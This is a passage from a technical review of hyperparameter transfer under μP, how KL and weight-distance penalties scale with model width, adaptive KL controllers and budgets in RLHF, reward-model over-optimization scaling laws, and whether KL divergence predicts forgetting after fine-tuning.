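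They model the final loss at width n as

L = L∞ + A·n^(−α) + ½·C·n^γ·(ν − ν∞ − B·n^(−β))²,

where ν is the base-2 logarithm of the learning rate and ν∞ is its best value in an infinitely wide network. The second term is the loss that more width could still remove. The last term is the cost of using the wrong learning rate. At width n, using ν∞ instead of the best value costs an amount proportional to n^(γ−2β). Relative to the loss that more width could remove, this cost is proportional to n^κ, where

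κ = α − 2β + γ.

If κ is negative, errors matter less as models grow. For example, with α = 0.5, β = 0.5 and γ = 0, κ is −0.5, and making a model 16 times wider cuts the relative effect of the error by a factor of four. If β is only 0.1, κ is 0.3 and the same widening more than doubles the relative effect.

Transferring settings from a small model to a large one is most useful when, as width grows, the best settings converge faster than the loss. The small model must be wide enough to show which settings are best, but if it also performed as well as the large one, there would be no reason to train the large one. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) compares tuning at a small width with using the same computing budget to tune the large model directly. It proves that transfer does at least as well when the budget is large enough, provided that the settings are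 expressed in the right units and the loss clearly worsens as they move away from their best values.

Kalra and Barkeshli trained GPT-style models with widths from 128 to 2,048 and tested all 16 combinations of the four differences between μP and their version of standard scaling, which already divides every learning rate by n. Standard scaling was surprisingly close to μP on two of the three measures. Its loss at large widths was only slightly worse, and κ was strongly negative for both (−3.5 for standard scaling and −2.6 for μP). The main difference was in predictability, where standard scaling's error was about three times larger because training was unstable.

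Most of that difference came from the embedding. Standard scaling matched μP on all three measures once the researchers stopped dividing the embedding's learning rate by n, and the instability returned when they slowed the embedding's training in μP. The linear network above has the same weakness, since dividing every learning rate by n leaves its input weights almost untrained. That example does not explain why slow training in one layer makes the whole run unstable, which Kalra and Barkeshli also found surprising.

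Other parts of μP also matter, however. Adding its attention rule alone to standard scaling made κ positive, and so did removing that rule from μP. Transfer also became unreliable when the learning rate rose to its peak too quickly at the start of training, a detail the theory leaves out. These results come from one dataset and one run per combination of settings, with models of up to about a billion parameters.

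Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) write in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that the small model must train on the same dataset as the large one and should not be too narrow, though a width of about 500 is usually enough. They add that even then, μP does not guarantee that the copied settings are the best ones for the large model.

### What happens to a penalty on weight distance

The μP table also lets us work out how a penalty on the squared distance from the reference weights changes with width. Adam moves each weight by an amount proportional to its learning rate, so the squared distance for a layer is proportional to the number of weights times the square of that learning rate.

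| Weights | Number of weights | Typical change in each | Squared distance | Factor for λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | n | constant | n | 1/m |
| Hidden | n² | 1/n | constant | 1 |
| Output | n | 1/n | 1/n | m |

Here m is the width of the new model divided by the width at which the developer tuned λ. The factors in the last column keep each layer's penalty at its original size.

Suppose a developer tunes λ at a width of 256, where the input, hidden and output weights each contribute 1 to the squared distance. At a width of 4,096, m is 16 and the contributions become 16, 1 and 0.0625. The input weights now account for 94% of the penalty instead of a third. No single λ can correct this. Lowering λ enough to restore the old total would leave the penalty on the output weights about 90 times weaker than it was at a width of 256.

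Comparing gradients gives the same factors. In Kalra and Barkeshli's derivation, the gradient of the training loss is constant for each output weight and proportional to 1/n for each input or hidden weight. The gradient of the penalty is proportional to λ times the change in the weight. With one shared λ, this gradient is constant for input weights and proportional to 1/n for hidden and output weights. At 16 times the width, the penalty's gradient relative to the training loss's is therefore 16 times as strong for input weights and 1/16 as strong for output weights. Multiplying λ by 1/m for input weights, 1 for hidden weights and m for output weights restores the original balance in every layer.

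This scaling argument has not been tested as a rule. It assumes that the penalty is part of the loss and that training starts from random weights and runs for the same number of steps at each width. Fine-tuning, however, starts from pretrained weights, and *Tensor Programs V* explicitly excludes regularization from the settings expected to transfer.

### Why output penalties need no width factor

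μP keeps the changes in a model's logits the same size at every width, and the KL divergence depends only on the logits. Take a prompt where the model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, and suppose training raises the log-odds of "yes" by 0.4. The KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.02 nats whether the model has a width of 256 or 4,096. The penalty coefficient β therefore needs no correction for width. Its best value may still change, because a larger model can gain reward faster as it moves away from its reference model.

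The full Fisher penalty approximates the KL divergence, so it needs no width factor either. Suppose the log probability of an answer has a gradient of 1 with respect to each of n output weights, and each weight moves by 1/n in the direction that raises the log probability. The resulting changes in log probability add up to n · 1/n = 1, and the Fisher metric squares this total, which gives 1 at any width.

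Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, does not have this property. It squares the weights' effects before adding them, which gives n · (1/n)² = 1/n. The same calculation for the other layers shows that the penalty shrinks as 1/n for input weights and 1/n² for hidden weights. Under these assumptions, EWC would need its own width factors, even though rescaling individual weights does not affect it.

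### Transfer is different from invariance

μP can be written in several forms that train in exactly the same way but store different weights. In the form used above, the output weights start at about 1/n and have a learning rate proportional to 1/n. Another form stores weights n times larger, with a learning rate n times higher, and divides the network's output by n. *Tensor Programs V* shows that, under Adam, the two forms compute the same function after every training step.

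Each output weight is n times larger in the second form, so the squared distance is n² times larger, or about 17 million times at a width of 4,096. The squared distance therefore grows as n instead of shrinking as 1/n, and the factor for λ changes from m to 1/m. With a weight penalty added at the same λ, the two forms no longer train the same way. Using μP therefore does not make a weight penalty invariant, and the factors in the table apply only to the form we derived them for.

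No one can tell from a single network's weights whether it "is in μP", because μP and standard scaling give the same network and the same training run at the base width. They differ only in how the settings change at other widths. Geometric invariance, however, concerns a single function at a single width. A KL penalty is geometrically invariant whichever parameterization the developer uses for training. Even under μP, rescaling a neuron can change the ordinary weight distance without changing the function.

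An invariant distance does not determine how to train a larger model. In the linear network, let the output at x = 1 be the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, so the KL divergence is half the squared change in output. With standard scaling and a learning rate of 1, one training step produces a divergence of about 50 nats at width 100 and 500,000 nats at width 10,000. Under μP, it is about 0.02 nats at both widths. The KL divergence is invariant to reparameterization in all four cases, but only μP keeps it the same size as the network grows.

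## The case for fixing a budget and letting the coefficient vary

A developer who tunes a penalty coefficient β is mostly trying to control how far the model moves from its reference model. The developer can also set that distance directly by picking a KL budget, such as 4 nats, and having the training program find a β that keeps the model within it. On the next model, the developer reuses the budget and lets β change.

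Fixing a budget addresses two causes of failure that an invariant distance does not fix. In the earlier example, where two models differ in steepness, a budget of 4 nats stops both at the same distance, and β settles at 0.25 for one and 0.5 for the other. If the developer switches to a reward model whose scores are ten times larger, β also becomes ten times larger and both models end up where they did before. The case for budgets therefore depends on whether the best distance varies less across models than the best coefficient does.

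### The constrained objective

With a budget K, training looks for the weights θ that

maximize J(θ) subject to KL(fine-tuned || reference) ≤ K.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* writes the RLHF problem in this form, with the divergence averaged over prompts. The coefficient that enforces the limit is the slope of the trade-off curve at K, so a budget and a penalty can lead to the same models. But when something else changes, such as the scale of the reward, a fixed budget lets the coefficient adjust. In the yes-or-no example, a budget of 0.368 nats lets the model say "yes" with probability 0.9. If the reward for "yes" rises from 1 to 10, the β needed to enforce the budget rises from 0.455 to 4.55, and the probability stays at 0.9. If β were fixed at 0.455, the same increase in reward would make the model almost never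 say "no".

With a fixed budget, the developer still has to choose which prompts to measure the distance on and whether to limit it per answer or per token.

### A controller for the coefficient

Ziegler and colleagues found that a fixed β did not reliably fix the distance even on one model. Runs that differed only in their random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training. After each measurement, their program computes the relative error

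e = (measured KL − target) / target,

limits e to the range from −0.2 to 0.2, and replaces β with β·(1 + 0.1·e). If the model has moved too far, β rises and pulls it back. If it has room to spare, β falls. The table follows five updates with a target of 6 nats and a starting β of 0.1.

| Update | Measured KL | Relative error | Error after limiting | New β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.0990 |
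| 2 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0990 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1005 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.1025 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1035 |

The limit on e keeps each change in β to 2% or less, so β takes about 35 updates to double. This makes the controller stable but slow. At the start of training the two models are identical and the KL divergence is zero, so β begins to fall. If the divergence takes 50 updates to approach its target, β drops from 0.1 to about 0.036. The model may then overshoot the target, and β takes another 51 updates to return to 0.1. Runs as long as those of Ziegler and colleagues, with nearly 2,000 batches on the style tasks, leave plenty of time for β to recover.

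They set the target KL divergence at 10 nats for continuing a story in a positive tone and 6 nats for vivid description, but went back to fixed coefficients for summarization. They also found that a model held at a given KL divergence does not necessarily reach the highest reward possible at that distance. After two million sampled continuations, the reward was still significantly below that maximum, though longer training mostly closed the gap.

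The method is now a standard tool. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* implements it using a starting coefficient, a target and a number that controls how fast the coefficient adjusts, all supplied by the user. *Pixelis* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, uses a more elaborate controller to keep the KL divergence per token between 0.10 and 0.20. The controller responds to the current error, the sum of past errors and how quickly the error is changing, with a separate strength, or gain, for each. The same three gains worked for two training methods at eight billion parameters, but *Pixelis* advises retuning them at other scales.

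A controller can therefore replace one setting that doesn't transfer with three that may not. Poor gains usually do less harm than a poor β, since they mainly affect how quickly and smoothly the model reaches its target, not where the target is, but they can still spoil a run. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports that a model trained with adaptive control began to lose reward partway through, and explains that the model had moved so far from the reference model that the KL term came to dominate the reward. Some loss of proxy reward is expected whenever a controller pulls a model back after an overshoot.

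### How true quality changes with distance

To choose a budget, a developer needs to know how far a model can move before its answers get worse. The proxy reward can't show this, because it usually keeps rising even after they do. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead and treated its score, the gold reward, as the measure of what is really wanted. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of the labels to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

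They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that limits how much the model changes at each update. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n leaves the weights alone, but its chosen answers follow a new distribution, whose KL divergence from the original is

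ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell. With d = √KL, the curves followed

gold reward = d·(α − b·d) for best-of-n,

gold reward = d·(α − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and b are constants fitted to each proxy. The α term gives the early gain, roughly in proportion to √KL. The b term describes the damage from over-optimization, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from.

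Setting the derivative to zero gives the best distance, which is d = α/(2b) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The table shows the reinforcement learning case with α = 1.

| b | KL at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7.4 nats | 1.36 |
| 0.44 | 12.7 nats | 1.57 |
| 0.40 | 20.1 nats | 1.79 |

The position of the peak is very sensitive to b, but the curve is so flat near its top that, under this law, a budget can be wrong by a third and still work well. A developer who estimates b as 0.44 when it is really 0.40 will stop at 12.7 nats instead of 20.1, but will lose only about 2% of the gold reward.

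The evidence for the best-of-n law is unusually good. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, where it still held. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after seeing all their data, so they could only check it by fitting the early part of each curve and predicting the rest. That formula also cannot be right near zero, because its slope there is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, although it eventually grew roughly in line with √KL.

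For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. A budget that suits a small reward model is therefore too strict for a large one, even if the language model stays the same.

### Does the best budget depend on the size of the model?

Gao and colleagues also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same for both models. A second comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

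This is the best evidence for carrying over a budget. If the larger model gained less gold reward while the gap stayed the same, its proxy reward must also have risen less. A flatter proxy curve needs a smaller β to reach the same distance, so the coefficient would have had to change even though the best budget did not. But the comparison covers only two model sizes, and the researchers call for a more detailed study.

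Another of their experiments supports the idea that only the distance matters. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with several penalty coefficients and found that its gold reward depended on the KL divergence it had reached, regardless of the coefficient. A stronger penalty made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run early. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which made the proxy more misleading. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

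Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a run that reached 4 nats after 100 steps would reach about 16 after 200. If this pattern holds in general, a developer could enforce a budget without a coefficient by stopping training at the right time.

The evidence from DPO and related algorithms is less favourable. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three algorithms with seven coefficients each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. At the same value of the coefficient β, the smallest model reached a much higher KL divergence than the larger ones and began to over-optimize almost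 at once, while the largest was more resistant.

The difference from the earlier result may arise because in DPO the language model is also its own reward model, so increasing its size improves both. Gao and colleagues had already found that larger reward models tolerate more optimization. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, which has the same form as the best-of-n law, fitted about as well, so these data aren't enough to distinguish the two laws.

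Raychev and colleagues found another effect of size when training story-writing models against a judge that reasons before giving its verdict. The four-billion-parameter writer's gold rating peaked around step 320, and the eight-billion-parameter writer's around step 130. With a judge that gave only a verdict, larger writers achieved higher gold ratings and did not show this early decline. These results locate the peak by number of steps rather than KL divergence, so they don't directly contradict those of Gao and colleagues. The larger writer may have reached the same KL divergence in fewer steps. Raychev and colleagues had only smoothed KL measurements for their tests of β, which they say do not establish a safe limit.

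### Setting the budget from the amount of preference data

More human comparisons make a better reward model, so they should permit a larger budget. Gao and colleagues saw this effect but found no clean rule for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, they argue, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

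√( min(ln M, K) ).

The smaller of the two sets the limit. If K is small, the model can't move far enough to use the information from the comparisons, and if M is small, the reward model has too little information to guide a longer move.

Their proof treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Only a fraction p of the answers suits any given prompt. A standard inequality limits how much the average of a quantity can change when its distribution moves by K nats. Applied to the reward, it gives

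gain ≤ K/t + t·σ²/2

for every positive number t. The best choice, t = √(2K)/σ, gives a limit of σ·√(2K). This accounts for the square-root growth in RLHF. It is also exactly what the e^(r/β) rule achieved in the earlier bell-curve example, so no other policy can earn more within the same budget.

The limit from the data depends on how many answers were compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt, and the labels contain no information about any others. Even someone who knew the rewards of all 2pM answers could only choose the highest. The highest of N draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ·√(2·ln N) above the mean, so the data limit the average gain to σ·√(2·ln(1 + 2pM)).

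Aouad and colleagues then show how to come close to both limits. They spend the M comparisons on ranking about √(2M) answers by comparing every pair. For each prompt, the policy draws a random group of about e^K suitable answers from this set and returns the one with the highest rank. Picking one answer from a group of s adds at most ln s nats, so the policy stays within its budget. The gain grows as the square root of the smaller of K and ln(p√(2M)). Noisy labels change only the constant.

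K should therefore grow in step with ln(pM). Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the upper limit by ln 10, about 2.3 nats, and the guaranteed level by half as much. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, but it only shifts the limit by a constant, so it hardly affects these increases. This makes the rule more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for choosing the first one.

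The gains from data are also slow. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the upper limit on K from 7.1 to 13.3 nats and raises the greatest possible reward gain by only 37%.

To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. Then they generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the highest gold reward each proxy could reach by best-of-n. They also tested exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled answers by the e^(r/β) rule. For each setting, the fit used ten proxies trained on different amounts of data. The table shows how much of the variation in peak reward each of four formulas explains.

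| Proxy, labels and method | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels, best-of-n | 99.2% | 99.0% | 80.3% | 57.1% |
| 0.6B, noisy labels, best-of-n | 95.1% | 95.4% | 77.5% | 53.7% |
| 1.7B, noisy labels, best-of-n | 96.3% | 95.7% | 74.3% | 51.1% |
| 4B, exact labels, tilting | 97.0% | 96.3% | 72.1% | 47.6% |

Logarithmic growth clearly fits the data better than anything faster, but the data barely distinguish √(ln M) from ln M. For the smallest proxy with noisy labels, ln M fits slightly better. The fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so they support the rule for K only indirectly. All the answers came from one four-billion-parameter model, and Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies.

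The theory also doesn't explain why the gold reward falls after its peak. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the data, so the two agree on average. In that case, extra optimization stops helping but never lowers the gold reward. Real reward models are less well calibrated, so exceeding the budget can be worse than the formula predicts.

The timing of data collection may matter more than the total. Suppose a developer gathered new comparisons during training and retrained the reward model k times. Gao and colleagues calculate that, if α and b stay constant and the distances d add up, the best total d would be k times larger and the best KL divergence k² times larger. Four rounds would therefore allow 16 times the budget. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, four times as many comparisons add at most ln 4, or 1.4 nats, to the budget. The two calculations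 rest on different assumptions, since Aouad and colleagues require the developer to choose all the comparisons before learning anything about the rewards. Gao and colleagues did not test their calculation, and expect it to fail if k is too large.

### Different methods need different budgets

A KL budget chosen for one training method does not carry over to another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to damage it. Best-of-n selects from answers the original model already gives, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning updates the model repeatedly, and each update starts from the model the previous one produced.

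Some changes use up the budget without affecting the reward. Suppose the reference model opens one answer in 20 with "Certainly", and fine-tuning makes the model do so every time. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is ln 20, or about 3 nats. A budget of 4 nats then leaves 1 nat for everything else. Conversely, a small, targeted change can alter behaviour greatly while adding little KL divergence. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization between methods, although it gives consistent results within each method.

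Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look more alike when the gold reward is plotted against the proxy reward instead of the KL divergence. Even then, reinforcement learning at first needs a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward as best-of-n, and its gold reward later peaks higher. A developer who chose a budget with best-of-n, which takes much less compute to test, would therefore probably stop reinforcement learning too soon. Similarly, the agreement between best-of-n and tilting doesn't show that the rule linking K to ln M holds for reinforcement learning, because both methods reweight answers from a fixed model.

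### Predicting reinforcement learning curves on new models

Budgets would be most useful if we could use small models to predict how a large model's performance will change during training. Several studies from 2026 test such predictions for reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. They measure success rates against compute or the number of attempts, not gold reward against KL divergence, so they provide only indirect evidence about budgets.

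A curve that fits early scores well may not predict later ones. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted a straight line and an S-shaped curve to early scores against the logarithm of compute, and both fit about equally well. Beyond that range the two diverged, and which was more accurate depended on the training run and the benchmark. The level at which the S-shaped curve flattened did not reliably predict a model's eventual ceiling.

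Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict whether a small model would learn a rare move in their puzzles by estimating how many groups of attempts would include a success with that move. When they expected about 35 such groups over a run, the model had even odds of learning it. They fitted one formula to 910 runs with 13 combinations of model size and training settings, leaving out one combination at a time. The formula predicted left-out combinations that lay between the others, such as higher learning rates, but failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes, which lay outside the range. All the models were tiny, with at most 85 million parameters.

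*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports better results. Its formula covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the researchers fitted it to models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. It gave low errors at two other sizes, 32 and 410 million. Both lie within the fitted range, so this agrees with the pattern in the puzzle experiments. In a harder test, the researchers removed all runs of one size and refitted everything. They treat the error on the 680-million-parameter model as the minimum error to expect from their predictions at one and two billion.

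Part of a curve may carry over from one model to another even when the whole curve does not. In *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked how many attempts a base model needs to match its reinforcement-learned version, given a good way of sampling the base model's answers. If the trained model gets N attempts, the base model needs about c·N^q. The exponent q depended on the benchmark. It was 0.6 for one set of mathematics problems and 1.0 for science questions and instruction following. The multiplier c depended on the model, varying threefold across seven models.

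When Sun and colleagues applied the settings from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to other models without adjustment, the average error in the predicted success rate was 2.6 percentage points for the 14-billion-parameter version, 11.0 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version and 10.2 for a Llama model. Fitting a single number to each model's mathematics results, while keeping the exponents fixed, cut the Llama error to 3.7 points. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was still hard to predict, with an average error of 9.4 points on four benchmarks not used in the fit, compared with 2.8 for the seven-billion-parameter model.

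## Does the distance predict what fine-tuning destroys?

A useful distance must be invariant and also grow with the damage that fine-tuning does. A distance that equals zero for every pair of models is invariant, but penalizing it protects nothing. Output penalties, Fisher penalties and KL budgets all assume that their distances grow with the damage. Researchers can test this assumption by fine-tuning many models, measuring several distances for each, and checking which one best predicts how much the models forget.

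### Learning odd and even

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) made the most complete comparison of this kind in *RL's Razor*. They wanted to explain why reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, and they ran most of their experiments on a three-layer network small enough to train thousands of times. The network classifies two sets of pictures, handwritten digits and items of clothing. For the digits, the task is to tell odd from even. The network answers with a digit, and any digit of the right parity counts as correct, so a picture of a 4 has five correct answers.

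The researchers pretrained the network on 500 pictures from each set, choosing each digit's label at random from the five correct ones. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. One supervised version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another split the even digits between the labels 0 and 4 and the odd ones between 1 and 5. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct answer. Each method produced about 500 networks, counting different learning rates and checkpoints.

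For each distance, Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve to the amount of forgetting. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

| Distance from the original network | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Change in output probabilities, L2 | 0.56 |
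| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |

(L1 adds up absolute changes and L2 adds up squared ones. The spectral norm is the most that a weight change can stretch any input.)

The output distances in the table compare the networks on digits, the new task, rather than on clothing, the task they were forgetting. Being able to predict forgetting from the new task alone would be very convenient for developers, who always have data for that task but can rarely list everything a model could do before.

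Invariance does not explain the ranking. The L2 distance between output probabilities is as invariant as KL divergence, yet it predicted forgetting no better than the spectral norm, which changes when someone rescales a neuron. One likely reason is that L2, unlike KL divergence, gives no extra weight to changes in very rare answers.

### The oracle labels

A correlation between KL divergence and forgetting could arise because more aggressive training increases both. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore changed the divergence deliberately. For each picture, they took the original network's probabilities, removed the wrong answers and rescaled the rest to sum to one. They called the result the oracle distribution because it is the closest perfectly accurate distribution to the original network's.

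Suppose that, given an image of a 4, the original network assigns a probability of 0.19 to each of the five even digits and splits the remaining 0.05 among the odd digits. Three ways of labelling the image are all fully correct, but they require very different amounts of change.

| Labels for a picture of a 4 | Reverse KL from the original network |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1.66 |
| Half 0, half 4 | 0.97 |
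| All five even digits equally (oracle) | 0.05 |

Supervised training on oracle labels preserved more of the clothing task than reinforcement learning did, and gave the best trade-off in the study. A network trained on labels generated by a reinforcement-learned network matched its teacher. A network's final probabilities therefore seemed to matter more than the training method. Reinforcement learning does well because it samples the model's own answers and strengthens the correct ones, so it tends towards a solution to which the model already gives fairly high probability.

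The oracle test is good evidence that smaller changes cause less forgetting, but it doesn't show that KL divergence predicts forgetting better than other distances do. The oracle labels are close to the random labels from pretraining, so learning them probably required only small changes in the weights and activations too.

### Language models and a robot

In their larger experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter robot-control model, on picking up a can. To measure what the models had lost, they tested the language model on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers. With reinforcement learning, the language model's earlier abilities stayed almost unchanged, even without a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning led to similar scores on the new tasks but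 much larger losses in earlier abilities.

For the language models, forward KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The typical prediction error was about half the overall spread, compared with a fifth for the small network. The researchers attribute the weaker fit to measurement noise and point out that the errors average zero. A least-squares fit of this kind makes the errors average zero whatever their cause, so that average doesn't rule out a missing factor.

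They also compared Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters under supervised fine-tuning on chemistry. The larger models started out more capable, but all three showed much the same trade-off between gaining new abilities and keeping old ones. They did not plot forgetting against KL divergence in this comparison, so we can't tell whether a single KL budget would have suited all three sizes.

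Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, argue that many studies, including Shenfeld and colleagues', exaggerate the damage from supervised fine-tuning by using high learning rates. Shenfeld and colleagues used learning rates of 0.00001 or higher on language models. At a tenth of that minimum, Lin and colleagues' models learned new medical and shopping tasks about as well and kept most of their general abilities. This weakens the case against supervised fine-tuning more than the case for KL divergence as a predictor of that damage, since a lower learning rate should also reduce the divergence.

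### Can the Fisher metric recover?

An R² of 0.58 is poor for a metric meant to convert weight changes into KL divergence. In the metric's defense, the conversion is accurate only for small changes. The learning rates in the digit experiment covered a 300-fold range, and many of the networks had probably moved well beyond the range of a quadratic approximation. The calculation also probably used only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, because the full matrix for this network would have nearly 300 billion entries.

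The comparison also changed both the measure and the data, since Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL divergence on digits but computed the Fisher matrix on clothing. If anything, using clothing should have helped the Fisher measure, because it should then estimate how far the network's answers about clothing have changed, which is close to forgetting itself. The difference in data is therefore a weaker defence of the Fisher measure than it seems.

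The last defence of the Fisher metric is that the full table covers only one toy network. For language models, the study reports a fit for forward KL alone, so it does not show that forward KL predicts better than the Fisher metric there. The table also omits ordinary squared weight distance, the obvious alternative to a Fisher-weighted distance.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, offer a better argument for the Fisher metric. They say that KL divergence on a new task can stand in for forgetting only when the old and new tasks are similar, and that the distance that matters is the one on old prompts. For that distance they prove a guarantee:

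loss of reward on the old task ≤ B · √(H·K/2),

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and K is the average forward KL per token on the old task. The average reward can't fall by more than B times the total variation between the two models' answers. Total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, and the divergence of a whole answer is H·K.

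Accuracy can fall by at most 10 percentage points when rewards are 0 or 1, answers are 200 tokens long and the divergence is 0.0001 nats per token. At 0.01 nats per token the limit rises to 100 points, so it is uninformative. A divergence measured only on new prompts gives no such guarantee.

Old prompts are often unavailable, so Luo and colleagues approximate their divergence with a Fisher penalty, and then approximate that penalty. After each task, their method identifies the weights that moved most and penalizes further changes to them. A four-billion-parameter vision-language model trained this way on five tasks in a row reached an average final accuracy of 67.3%, compared with 55.9% with the best standard reinforcement learning method. Its answers to earlier tasks also changed much less.

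That gain is weaker evidence for the Fisher metric than it seems. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave 56.2%, so the choice of weights mattered. But the Fisher approximation implies a penalty on squared changes, which reached only 57.4% with the chosen weights. Nearly all the improvement depended on penalizing absolute changes instead. This keeps most protected weights almost exactly where they were, and the derivation doesn't predict that it would work better.

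### A correlation of 0.52

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, studied the same question at the same time and found a much weaker link. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge, or Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from either a larger model or the original model. Across 18 combinations of model, method and task, the correlation between forward KL and the average drop on other tasks was 0.52, so a linear fit explains only 27% of the variation in that drop.

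The table gives some of their results for the two smallest models.

| Model and training task | Method | KL divergence | Average drop on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | Own answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | Larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | Reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | Own answers | 796.7 | 25.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | Larger model's answers | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |
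| Llama 1B, Countdown | Reinforcement learning | 70.6 | −0.6 |

A divergence of 3.0 came with a 14-point drop on one task, while a divergence of 70.6 came with no drop on another, so no single KL budget could suit both. Much of the mismatch comes from combining tasks whose divergences have very different scales, perhaps partly because their answers differ in length. Calculated separately for each training task from the same 18 results, the correlation rises to 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for both knowledge and Countdown.

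Those higher figures mostly reflect the gap between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, which has both higher divergence and more forgetting. Between the two supervised methods, KL divergence predicted forgetting poorly. In four of the six comparisons on the same model and task, the method with the larger divergence caused less forgetting. Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, so some of these reversals may be noise.

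Other tests also give mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on invented news stories or biomedical articles. With the news stories, KL divergence correlated positively (0.22 to 0.54) with the loss of mathematics and instruction-following ability. With the biomedical articles, three of the four correlations were negative. Each correlation is based on only six models, so even a value of 0.8 could be due to chance.

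The training method also matters. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compares GRPO with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and favour those that score well. Under evolution strategies, accuracy on an earlier task fell as KL divergence grew. Under GRPO, accuracy stayed stable over a wide range of divergences, so there was little forgetting for KL divergence to predict.

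### Does lowering the divergence help?

A distance that predicts what fine-tuning destroys isn't necessarily a good penalty. Training with a penalty can lower the measured distance without protecting the abilities at risk, especially if the developer measures it on the wrong prompts.

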